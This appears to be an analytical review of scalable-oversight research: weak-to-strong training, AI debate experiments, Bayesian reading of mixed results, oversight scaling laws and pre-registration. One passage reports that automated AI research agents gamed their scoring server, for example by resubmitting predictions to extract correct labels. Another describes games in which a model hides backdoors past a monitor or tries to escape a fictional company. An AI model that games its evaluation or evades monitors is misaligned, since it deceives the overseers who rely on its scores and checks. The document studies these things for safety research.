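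The study reports no error bars with these scores, but accuracy rose on all four datasets, which is less likely to be luck than a rise on one. Debate-assisted teaching may well have a small benefit. However, most of the gain came from averaging four teachers that had read different debates. With a single teacher that had read a debate, accuracy was at most 0.2 points higher than with ordinary training. The result therefore supports combining several differently informed teachers more than it supports debate.

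### Nine AI agents and a single score

Measuring the PGR takes little computation, which makes weak-to-strong training an attractive problem for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings, and a server returned the PGR of each set of predictions they submitted. The task was to predict preferences between chatbot replies, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student.

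Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. This is in line with the poor results in 2023 for reward modelling, the kind of task that had gone worst. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their result is striking, even though the comparison favours them somewhat because the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could try anything.

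Many of the agents' ideas combined the teacher's labels with signs of what the student had already learned. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the labels that best fitted the student's internal grouping of the examples. Another reached 0.93 by favouring examples where the teacher's label matched a pattern found inside the student, then training 16 copies and averaging their answers. Filtering labels had failed for EleutherAI but worked here, possibly because ordinary training left much more room for improvement on this task.

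The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it regardless of the teacher's answer. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and checking which version scored higher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

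Even without cheating, entries can score too well when attempts are unlimited. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.5 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 100 attempts would then score about 0.75 on average, although the method had not improved. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to judge the final one. Limiting submissions did not help much, because at any practical limit the agents used them more carefully. The 0.97 is therefore best read as the result of a search, and the tests on other data are better evidence of how good the method is.

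Those tests had mixed results. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The researchers tuned its settings for the new tasks but did not change the method itself. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. A developer who had seen only the first two sets of scores would have had good reason to trust the second method.

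Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's data and training systems. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the more detailed technical account, it had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that they did a poor job of drawing out Sonnet 4's own preferences, which the method needs. A single trial of one method is weak evidence against the whole approach, but this is the only one of these experiments on a production model.

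In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported better transfer from a similar project, in which agents looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, out of models. The agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Because the agents were not doing weak-to-strong training, the result supports automated research more than it supports that method.

### Which of the doubts from 2023 have researchers tested?

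The most direct evidence on whether future models will easily copy human errors is still the 2023 test in which the student could read the teacher's answer in the question. That test went very badly. The later experiments described here used small language models as teachers, so they do not show how a student that can predict its human supervisor well would behave. The 0.97 result does not resolve the worry either, because the agents' methods look for labels that disagree with what the student seems to believe, and a student that had learned to predict its supervisor's opinions might show no such disagreement.

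Researchers have done more work on the other doubt, that the student's pre-training text made the tasks too easy. Yao and colleagues' finding that the effect appears only after enough pre-training gives this doubt some support, and so does *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). In its experiments with reinforcement learning, Qwen models whose pre-training suited mathematics and science learned well from weak supervision in those subjects but failed on graph problems, and Llama models failed in every subject. In part of that study, the supervision was weak because there were only eight training examples, not because the teacher was less able.

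Neither study shows whether the student needs to have read people doing the task well or only needs to understand the subject, however it gained that understanding. The second would be much better news for supervising superhuman systems. The closest test so far is the 2023 image experiment, whose student had learned from unlabelled pictures. Repeating the 2023 chess puzzles with a student that had learned only by playing against itself would be a stricter test, because the original models had read games by strong human players.

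Some experiments, such as *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, have moved to subjects closer to what a developer would need to supervise. That study was prompted by the differences between existing experiments and real alignment. But in most of the work described here, the student still chooses between two answers. None of these experiments included the check that Burns and colleagues had proposed, which was to train another system against the student's scores. Wen and colleagues' agents give some idea of what that check might find, because they were similarly optimizing against a scoring server and found several ways to exploit it.

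## How far should a mixed result change one's confidence?

A mixed set of small-gap experiments should usually move confidence in an oversight method by ten percentage points or less. The number of successes matters less than the probability that the tests would have succeeded even if the method were useless at the gaps it is meant for. People rarely state that probability, so two people can read the same experiments and change their confidence in opposite directions.

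A *likelihood ratio* makes the probability explicit. It is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update, one turns confidence into odds and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a funder assigns a 0.3 probability to debate working at a large capability gap, which gives odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a small-gap test succeeds with probability 0.8 if debate works at the large gap and 0.6 if it doesn't. The second probability is above zero because a method can help a judge who is slightly behind the debaters without helping one who is far behind.

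A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and raises the funder's confidence from 0.3 to about 0.36. A null result has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, and lowers it to about 0.18. The null result changes her confidence more because she expected it less, having given a success an overall probability of 0.66. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes must cancel out, because anyone who expected a test to make her more confident should be more confident already.

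After three successes and two nulls, the combined ratio is 1.33³ × 0.5², or 0.59, and her confidence is about 0.20. She is less confident than before even though most of the tests succeeded, because three in five is the success rate she expected from a method that fails at large gaps. Offsetting one null takes two or three successes, and she would need eleven successes in a row to go from 0.3 to above 0.9.

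This assumes that the five tests are independent, which real tests seldom are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, but all of them concerned the same 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. Eight models judged debates that one model had written, so if those debates were poor, all eight results would suffer.

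A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of tests and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, five tests count as about 1.7. Scaling down the evidence in proportion puts the funder's confidence at about 0.26. If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and her confidence would be about 0.28. The mixed result rules out this limiting case, because five perfectly correlated tests would all have come out the same way.

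Suppose a supporter objects that present models debate so badly that a test fails with probability 0.4 whether or not debate works at large gaps. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the funder's confidence. But a test also succeeds with probability 0.6 either way, so the supporter must discount the successes too, and the funder stays at 0.3 after all five tests.

She could set some tests aside as invalid without being inconsistent, as long as her check didn't depend on who won. For example, she might count a test only if the debaters can find planted errors when they work alone. This check would remove lucky successes as well as unlucky failures.

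### Why people dispute the probabilities

The 0.8 and the 0.6 cannot come from past frequencies, because no one has a list of oversight methods that researchers tried first at small gaps and later at large ones. They have to come from a view about how the method might fail. Someone who worries about obfuscated arguments will expect a method that fails at large gaps to pass most small-gap tests, since debaters who are only slightly ahead of the judge may seldom be able to build such arguments, while someone who worries about biased judges will expect more failures at small gaps, where the bias is already present.

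How much a win for debate should raise one's confidence also depends on what debate is compared with. Consultancy is so easy to beat that a win over it might have probability 0.95 if debate works at large gaps and 0.9 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A win over a judge working alone is harder to get and should count for more.

These disagreements can determine whether the same results raise or lower a funder's confidence. Suppose a second funder also starts at 0.3, but thinks a small-gap test succeeds with probability 0.6 if debate works at large gaps and 0.4 if it doesn't. Three successes and two nulls raise her confidence to about 0.39 and lower the first funder's to 0.20, even though they agree about the result of every test.

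The size of an experiment also affects how strong a null result is as evidence. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 3.3 percentage points in one and 4.6 in the other. They therefore read these results as ruling out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, not as showing that debate had no effect. In the gpt-oss pairing, they would have missed a real gain of two points about six times in ten. That null result is strong evidence against a gain like the 14 points in the successful pairings, but weak evidence against a small one.

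### Which assumption failed?

A supporter of an oversight method can blame a failed test on something other than the method. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, only together with assumptions about their instruments and conditions. A failed prediction therefore implies that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general.

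A debate experiment depends on many assumptions, including that the debaters have had enough training to find good arguments, that the gap between them and the judge is wide enough for the judge to need help, and that the task resembles the ones that matter. Carro and colleagues name several such assumptions that may explain their mixed results with AI judges. They point to the narrow gap, the emphasis on facts, and the instructions for judges with an assigned belief. Those judges had to answer from that belief but also revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, which they may have found contradictory.

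Duhem's point weakens a null result as evidence against debate but doesn't make it worthless. In the worked example, suppose there was an even chance that the debaters had enough training. If debate works at large gaps, the test succeeds with probability 0.95 with well-trained debaters and 0.65 with undertrained ones, which averages 0.8. If debate doesn't work there, the probability is 0.6 in both cases. A null still lowers confidence to 0.18. If debate does work, the odds are now seven to one that the debaters were undertrained, so a supporter can reasonably offer that as the likeliest explanation for the null. She should still be less confident in debate than she was before the test.

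The supporter can also test the excuse that the debaters had too little training by repeating the experiment with debaters who have clearly had enough. A second null result would lower her confidence from 0.18 to about 0.03, and a success would raise it to about 0.25. The repeat is much more informative than the first test because she can no longer blame a null result on too little training, which was her best alternative explanation.

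### Repairs that predict something new

Scientists often protect a theory by changing one of the assumptions around it, and sometimes they are right to. In the 1840s astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the planet he predicted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos considered such a change good if it predicts something new and at least some of its predictions come true, and bad if it only saves the theory from the result that prompted the change.

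The excuse that debaters were undertrained passes this test reasonably well. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind found that debate had little benefit when no text was hidden from the judge, but they had not trained any models to debate. If that was the reason, training should help. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained a model in both roles and found that the judge stayed reliable for longer, which they call a "positive update" on debate. However, they first had to fix their design by limiting the length of criticisms. The fix solved the problem, but it would be more convincing if it also worked with a new judge or another subject.

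Kenton and colleagues also comment on the rival experiment, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The other team's model had already nearly mastered its easier mathematics problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. If this explains why the results differ, spurious objections should become rarer on harder problems without the limit. The explanation is plausible, but until someone runs that experiment, it is only an untested reason to discount a result unfavorable to debate.

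Elasky and colleagues chose their condition for success, a critic that classifies solutions better than the judge does, after they knew which pairings had succeeded. But the condition implies that a better judge should benefit less from debate, which they could test. They gave the debates from their most successful programming pairing to a judge as large as the debaters, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This was almost entirely because the judge's score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score after debate barely changed.

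This result counts in favour of the condition because it could have gone the other way. But it used the same problems and debates. A stricter test would be to measure a new critic and judge separately and publish a forecast before running the debate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. They note that in the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. Their own results with AI judges look similar, but they call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

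The idea that debate helps only within a certain range of gaps between debaters and judges does not yet specify that range, so a supporter can explain away almost any null result by saying that the gap was too narrow or too wide. The human judges presumably faced the widest gap and still improved, so a supporter must also claim that people differ from models in some other way. The idea would pass Lakatos's test if someone named the range and then found gains inside it and none outside. That result would be bad news for debate, because developers want to use it for gaps wider than any that researchers have tested.

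### Is success weak evidence, and failure strong?

People often claim that success at a small gap is weak evidence, because the danger is at large gaps. Some add that failure is strong evidence, since a method that fails at a small gap will not work at a large one. Others reply that failure is weak evidence too, because today's models debate badly. Each claim implies something about how often the tests should succeed.

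The table applies different probabilities to the same starting confidence of 0.3. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| View | Chance of success if the method works at large gaps | Chance if it doesn't | After one success | After one null | After three successes and two nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Success is weak evidence, failure is strong | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
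| Success is strong evidence, failure is weak | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Neither is evidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The same five results can therefore leave someone almost certain that debate fails at large gaps or almost certain that it works, but neither extreme view fits the results well. If success is weak evidence and failure is strong, debate should pass nearly every small-gap test, and it has failed too many. If failure is weak evidence because models debate badly, successes should be rarer than they are. Someone who dismisses both successes and failures, as in the last row, is consistent but has no reason to cite any of these experiments.

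The claim that success at a small gap is weak evidence is mostly right when the feared failure appears only at a wide gap. This may be true of obfuscated arguments and of a model that behaves well until it can safely deceive its supervisor. No number of successes with weaker models would rule out either failure. Other failures grow gradually, and researchers can look for them early by repeating a test at several gaps. In the 2023 chess experiments on weak-to-strong training, for instance, the benefit shrank as the gap widened. Success that holds steady across several gaps warrants a higher likelihood ratio than success at a single gap.

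Whether failure is strong evidence depends on the method. The argument assumes that a method's benefit can only fall as the gap widens. That is doubtful for debate when the gap is narrow, because a critic who is no better than the judge has nothing to teach her. We should expect a null result there even from a version of debate that works well at wider gaps. Both of Elasky and colleagues' failures were of this kind.

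If debate has shown no benefit because weak models debate badly, null results should become rarer as models improve. Early results fit this. GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage over consultancy in 2023, and debates between AI models helped judges the following year, in both cases with the text hidden from the judge. The explanation is less persuasive now, because when Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2 among the eight AI judges without an assigned belief. Anyone who still relies on this explanation should say how capable a debater would have to be before it no longer applied.

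### What happens as the gap widens?

One way to learn more from small gaps is to measure how success changes with the gap and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with games between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

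chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in every game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. As general ability increased, they expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when further ability brought no benefit. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where the best models had discovered perfect play. They then used four games closer to real oversight.

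- In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and voting. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers improved faster.
- In Debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge is the Guard. Judges improved with general ability on three of four sets of questions. The debaters' ability made little difference, presumably because a stronger model argues both sides better.
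- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program. The program must still pass its normal tests, give a wrong answer on an input that the Houdini chooses, and escape the Guard's notice. Houdinis improved much faster than Guards.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, while a Guard tries to contain it. A third model narrates and decides who won. Guards improved with general ability and Houdinis hardly did.

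Engels and colleagues calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly more able one, which in turn oversaw the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of four steps has an 85 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 52 per cent. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it oversees, but gives the process more chances to fail. The best number of steps varied from game to game.

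Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 51.7 per cent in Debate, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens, though the estimate for Debate levels off at about 50 per cent.

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent, which Elasky and colleagues cite as the highest, means that debate has almost stopped helping, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their much lower success rates do not show that they help less than debate.

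These percentages also depend heavily on the extrapolation. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. Beyond that range, Engels and colleagues assume that the straight lines continue and that neither side's skill levels off. If one side's line is too steep by a quarter of a point for each point of general ability, its rating will be off by 100 points at a gap of 400, which is enough to turn an even game into one the Guard wins 36 per cent of the time.

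The assumption that skill keeps rising is especially doubtful in Backdoor Code. More capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard. Once every model can write a working backdoor, more capable models should lose that advantage and the Houdinis' line should flatten. The estimate of 10.0 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic.

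Other assumptions could make the estimates too optimistic. Engels and colleagues played only single steps, so they could not see whether a mistake at one step makes the next more likely. Their calculation treats a stronger model as trustworthy once its Guard has won, although a win at Mafia does not make that model trustworthy. The Houdinis deceived because they were prompted to, and the debaters never cooperated to mislead the judge, as more advanced models might. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits.

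The researchers hope that more realistic games will one day give an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The current percentages are too fragile for that and should barely change anyone's confidence about a real 400-point gap. The slopes within the tested range are better evidence, but they differ so much between games that success in one kind of oversight should barely change one's confidence in another (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

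### What is a published success worth?

All these calculations assume that a reader sees every result. Under selective reporting, researchers publish successes more often than failures, or try several versions of an experiment and report the one that worked. These two practices require different corrections.

Suppose researchers try three versions of a test and publish a success if any of them succeeds. If the versions are independent and each has the success probabilities from the worked example, the researchers will have something to publish 99 per cent of the time if debate works at large gaps and 94 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the published success falls from 1.33 for a single attempt to 1.06. The funder's confidence should therefore rise from 0.30 to only 0.31, whereas a success from a single attempt would have raised it to 0.36.

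Unpublished failures change the total evidence. If the funder knows of three successes and two null results, but researchers have left two more null results unpublished, her confidence should be about 0.06, not 0.20.

Publication bias is probably mild in research on debate. Researchers have published null results since 2022, and the mixed results from Carro and colleagues appeared at a major conference. A striking failure of a well-known proposal may be easier to publish than a modest success. The bias is harder to assess for experiments inside companies, because outsiders can't know how many were run.

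Repeated attempts at a design are the bigger concern. They are a normal part of making a method work, but they can inflate the result even when everyone is honest. To their credit, Kenton and colleagues report their failed early runs and say they tried three word limits and two sets of instructions for the critic. To discount their success properly, a reader would also need to know how many versions of debate they tried for each version of the training without debate.

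Elasky and colleagues are similarly open, calling their roughly 30 statistical comparisons exploratory. If debate had no effect, about one or two of the 30 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. But the three main gains remain significant after a correction for the five main comparisons, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The researchers also report trying a newer judge on one of the unsuccessful pairings and withholding the scores because the model kept repeating itself. That is a sensible reason, but readers cannot tell whether the newer judge would have confirmed the null result or turned it into a success.

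## What would a pre-registered test of an oversight method contain?

A pre-registered test of debate would set the models, task, comparison, sample size and smallest useful gain before anyone saw a result. It should also record what supporters and critics will do after each possible outcome. Many researchers in medicine and psychology have pre-registered their plans, and positive results became much rarer where they did. Very few researchers have also recorded what each side would do in response to the results.

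### The record in medicine and psychology

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000. It now has more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart disease trials from before and after that year. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, but only two of the 25 later ones did. Other things changed in those years too, but registration made it much harder for researchers to look at many health outcomes and then choose which to call the main one.

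Psychologists took up pre-registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. A public plan limits how far researchers can search their data for something that looks good, but a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. A *registered report* addresses both problems. Reviewers assess the question and methods before any data are collected, and the journal promises to publish the result, whatever it is, if the researchers follow the plan.

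Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44 per cent of 71 registered reports. They think that less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports plausibly explain much of the difference. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for repeating doubtful studies. Whatever the explanation, a reader learns little from one more supported hypothesis if 96 per cent of published hypotheses are supported.

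### Attempts in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that offered pre-registration as an alternative way to publish (cited in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023). In language processing, *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) listed questions for researchers to answer before a study and argued for registered reports. The main conferences did not adopt the practice, and *Reproducibility* (October 2025) noted that venues for AI research still did not require pre-registration.

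Some teams have voluntarily committed in advance to rules for acting on their results. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), researchers wrote down what they would do after each possible result, including null and adverse ones, before every experiment they paid for. Two of these rules later made them stop work they would have liked to continue. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a software team registered the conditions under which it would let an error detector act on a live system instead of only watching it, although the team was the only reviewer of its own plan. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on debate would need a similar commitment.

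A plan that stays on the researchers' own computers is weaker still, because readers have to trust the researchers about when it was written. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports that its predictions were frozen on 1 September 2026 and states that no third party certified the date.

Scalable oversight has at least one properly pre-registered experiment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer hard questions about law, medicine and an artificial language with a chatbot's help. They chose the questions so that the chatbot was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate. The researchers publicly registered eight hypotheses, the statistical tests for them and rules for excluding careless participants.

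Four hypotheses held, mostly ones about people moving towards the chatbot's answer. All three predictions that the two-sided arguments would help failed. The researchers had also predicted that people with the chatbot would beat the chatbot alone, but those people were right only 71 per cent of the time. In an unregistered comparison, people who had read both arguments did better on questions the chatbot got wrong. But on a registered secondary measure, their stated probabilities matched the answers less well. Without the plan, a writer could have reported the favourable results and left out the rest.

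Recchia and colleagues also reported where they departed from the plan, such as simplifying statistical models that did not run properly. But their criteria for supporting a hypothesis required only a significant effect in the right direction, and did not specify how large a benefit would be worth having.

### When opponents design the test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design an experiment together and state in advance which results would count against each of them. A prominent recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that something becomes conscious when a network that includes frontal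 areas broadcasts it widely.

Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions, and researchers who supported neither theory ran the tests. They showed 256 people pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the picture? | Areas at the back are enough | Frontal areas carry it too | Both did, but frontal areas lacked some details |
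| How long does the response last? | As long as the picture stays, at the back | A frontal burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | A lasting response at the back, and almost no frontal burst at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, some between front and back |

Each theory therefore failed at least one prediction that its own supporters had approved, but neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the limited number of electrodes at the back of the brain. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that participants may have paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished. After the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained,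 among other things, that the experiment had not tested the theory's central ideas.

The collaboration was still worthwhile, because anyone can now see which predictions failed and the excuses are specific enough to test. Before a test of debate, both sides should also agree that the prediction follows from the claim they care about, and they should register which excuses they will accept and how to check each one. For example, if undertrained debaters are an acceptable excuse, the plan should include a way to tell whether the debaters were undertrained.

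### How many problems does a test need?

Two numbers describe how reliable a planned test is. The *significance level*, usually 5 per cent, is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. *Power*, usually 80 per cent, is the chance of finding a real difference of a given size. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time without debate and 75 per cent with it, and that each condition uses its own set of problems. The number needed in each condition is

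n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 reflects the usual level and power. This gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 problems per condition. With 120 per condition, the test can reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points, such as 55 against 72 per cent. If accuracy starts at 70 per cent, the figure is about 15 points.

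Pairing makes the test much more efficient. The same judge model assesses the same solution twice, once with debate and once without, in separate conversations. Most problems are easy or hard in both conditions and no longer add noise, so only the problems where the judge is right once and wrong once matter. If s is their share of the total and d is the difference in accuracy, the number of problems is roughly

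n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

Detecting a five-point difference takes about 460 problems with s at 15 per cent, and about 240 with s at 8 per cent. If the two verdicts were unrelated, s would be 40 per cent in this example and the number needed would again be 1,250, so pairing would not help. With 120 paired problems and s at 15 per cent, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 10 points. Human judges remember problems they have seen, so a study with people has to give the two versions to different people and loses some of the benefit of pairing.

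A test can also fail to find a difference because it was too small. Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent without debate and 71 per cent with it, on 120 problems per condition. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 13, so the result is not evidence that debate is useless.

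An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference is too small to matter. The researcher names the smallest useful difference in advance, say five points, and tests whether the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The standard version uses a 90 per cent interval, though a 95 per cent interval is stricter. With 1,000 paired problems and s at 15 per cent, the same one-point gain would have an interval from about −1.4 to 3.4, and the researcher could conclude that debate had no useful effect in that test.

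### What Elasky and colleagues declared

The statistical appendix by Elasky and colleagues is among the most careful in this field. They compared conditions on the same problems and solutions, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the problems 10,000 times. They listed their families of comparisons and excluded fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. But they call the comparisons exploratory, and they mention no pre-registered plan in the paper or their online summary.

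In their gpt-oss pairing, the judge reached the same verdict after debate as after consultancy 92 per cent of the time. With that much agreement and 976 problems, a paired test can detect a difference in accuracy of about 2.5 points, compared with about 4.8 points for an unpaired test.

The intervals for the two unsuccessful pairings run from −0.9 to 3.7 points and from −3.4 to 3.1 points. If the researchers had registered five points as the smallest useful difference, both pairings would have passed an equivalence test, and the researchers could have reported evidence of no useful gain. If they had registered three points, neither pairing would have passed, so a reader who sets the smallest useful difference now, after seeing the intervals, can reach either conclusion.

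They calculated power only for those two pairings. The successful pairings on visual puzzles had 120 problems each. Their intervals imply that a test of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 12 and 14 points, and the measured gains were 14.0 and 15.7. When a test can detect only large effects, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high, so the true gains may well be smaller.

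The choice of prompt and judge also mattered a lot. Elasky and colleagues tested two judge models, each with two sets of instructions, on the same debates about programming problems. Debate's lead over consultancy ranged from 1.9 points, which could be chance, to 14.0, and all four setups are defensible. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because up to 13 per cent of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. A plan therefore needs the exact instructions and a rule for unreadable verdicts.

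Their choice of tasks raises a harder problem. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90 per cent of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the solution. The researchers blamed faulty tasks, and an audit flagged 57 per cent of the tasks. The audit looks sound, since it independently found nine of ten faults that other users had reported. The team used other benchmarks for its main experiments, and set aside a pilot on mathematics because the models often reached right answers by bad reasoning.

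These are good reasons, and the researchers disclosed them. But people seldom audit a benchmark when their method has just won on it. With a rule to audit every benchmark before running the first debate on it, benchmarks would get the same scrutiny whether the method won or lost.

### A template for one debate experiment

The plan in this table tests whether debate helps a judge who can see everything. The numbers are suggestions, and both sides should agree on them.

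| Part | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A critic makes a weaker judge better at telling right programs from wrong ones. The claim does not cover training. |
| Models and gap | Exact versions of two open models. Working alone on 400 other problems, the debater must solve at least 15 percentage points more than the judge. |
| Task | 1,000 programming problems, from contests held after registration where possible. The debater supplies one solution to each, and half of the solutions are wrong. |
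| Baseline | Open consultancy, with the same solution, judge and total length of argument |
| Main measure | Share of solutions that the judge classifies correctly. An unreadable verdict counts as an error. |
| Smallest useful difference | 5 percentage points |
| Sample size | 1,000 problems, rising to at most 2,000 by a fixed formula |
| Stopping rule | Nobody compares the two conditions until all the verdicts are in. |
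| Several comparisons | One main comparison. The plan lists all others as secondary and corrects for their number. |
| Validity check | The critic must find at least half of the errors planted in 100 other solutions. |
| History | Every model, prompt and task that the team tried beforehand |

Half of the solutions are wrong so that a judge who approves everything scores only 50 per cent. Consultancy gets the same length of argument, which guards against a gain that comes only from more text or computing. Elasky and colleagues checked for such a gain by adding a second consultant. Scores rose by 2.1 points in one pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 in another.

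The team chooses a sample size that makes the interval narrower than five points, so that it cannot include both zero and five. This requires about 6,150 × s problems, or 922 if s is 15 per cent. If the first 200 problems show that s is 25 per cent, the team needs about 1,540. A program can report s without revealing which condition is ahead, so adjusting the sample size doesn't bias the result. Looking at the results themselves would, because a team that tests for significance five times during the study and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive instead of 5.

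The team could use Holm's method for the secondary comparisons, such as comparing debate with a judge working alone. None of these comparisons can overturn the main result. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails.

The plan then lists what each party will do.

| Outcome | Supporters | Critics | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
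| The interval reaches 5 points or more and excludes zero | Claim a benefit at this gap only | Stop citing earlier null results as evidence that debate cannot help such judges | Pays for the same test at a wider gap |
| The whole interval is below 5 points | Stop claiming that debate usefully helps such judges | Do not claim that debate fails at wider gaps | Pays for a repeat only if supporters register what they will change and why |
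| The interval includes both zero and 5 | Do not cite the result | Do not cite the result | Decides whether to pay for a larger sample |
| The gap or the critic fails its check | Discard the result, even if debate won | Discard the result, even if debate lost | Pays for no further runs until the models pass |

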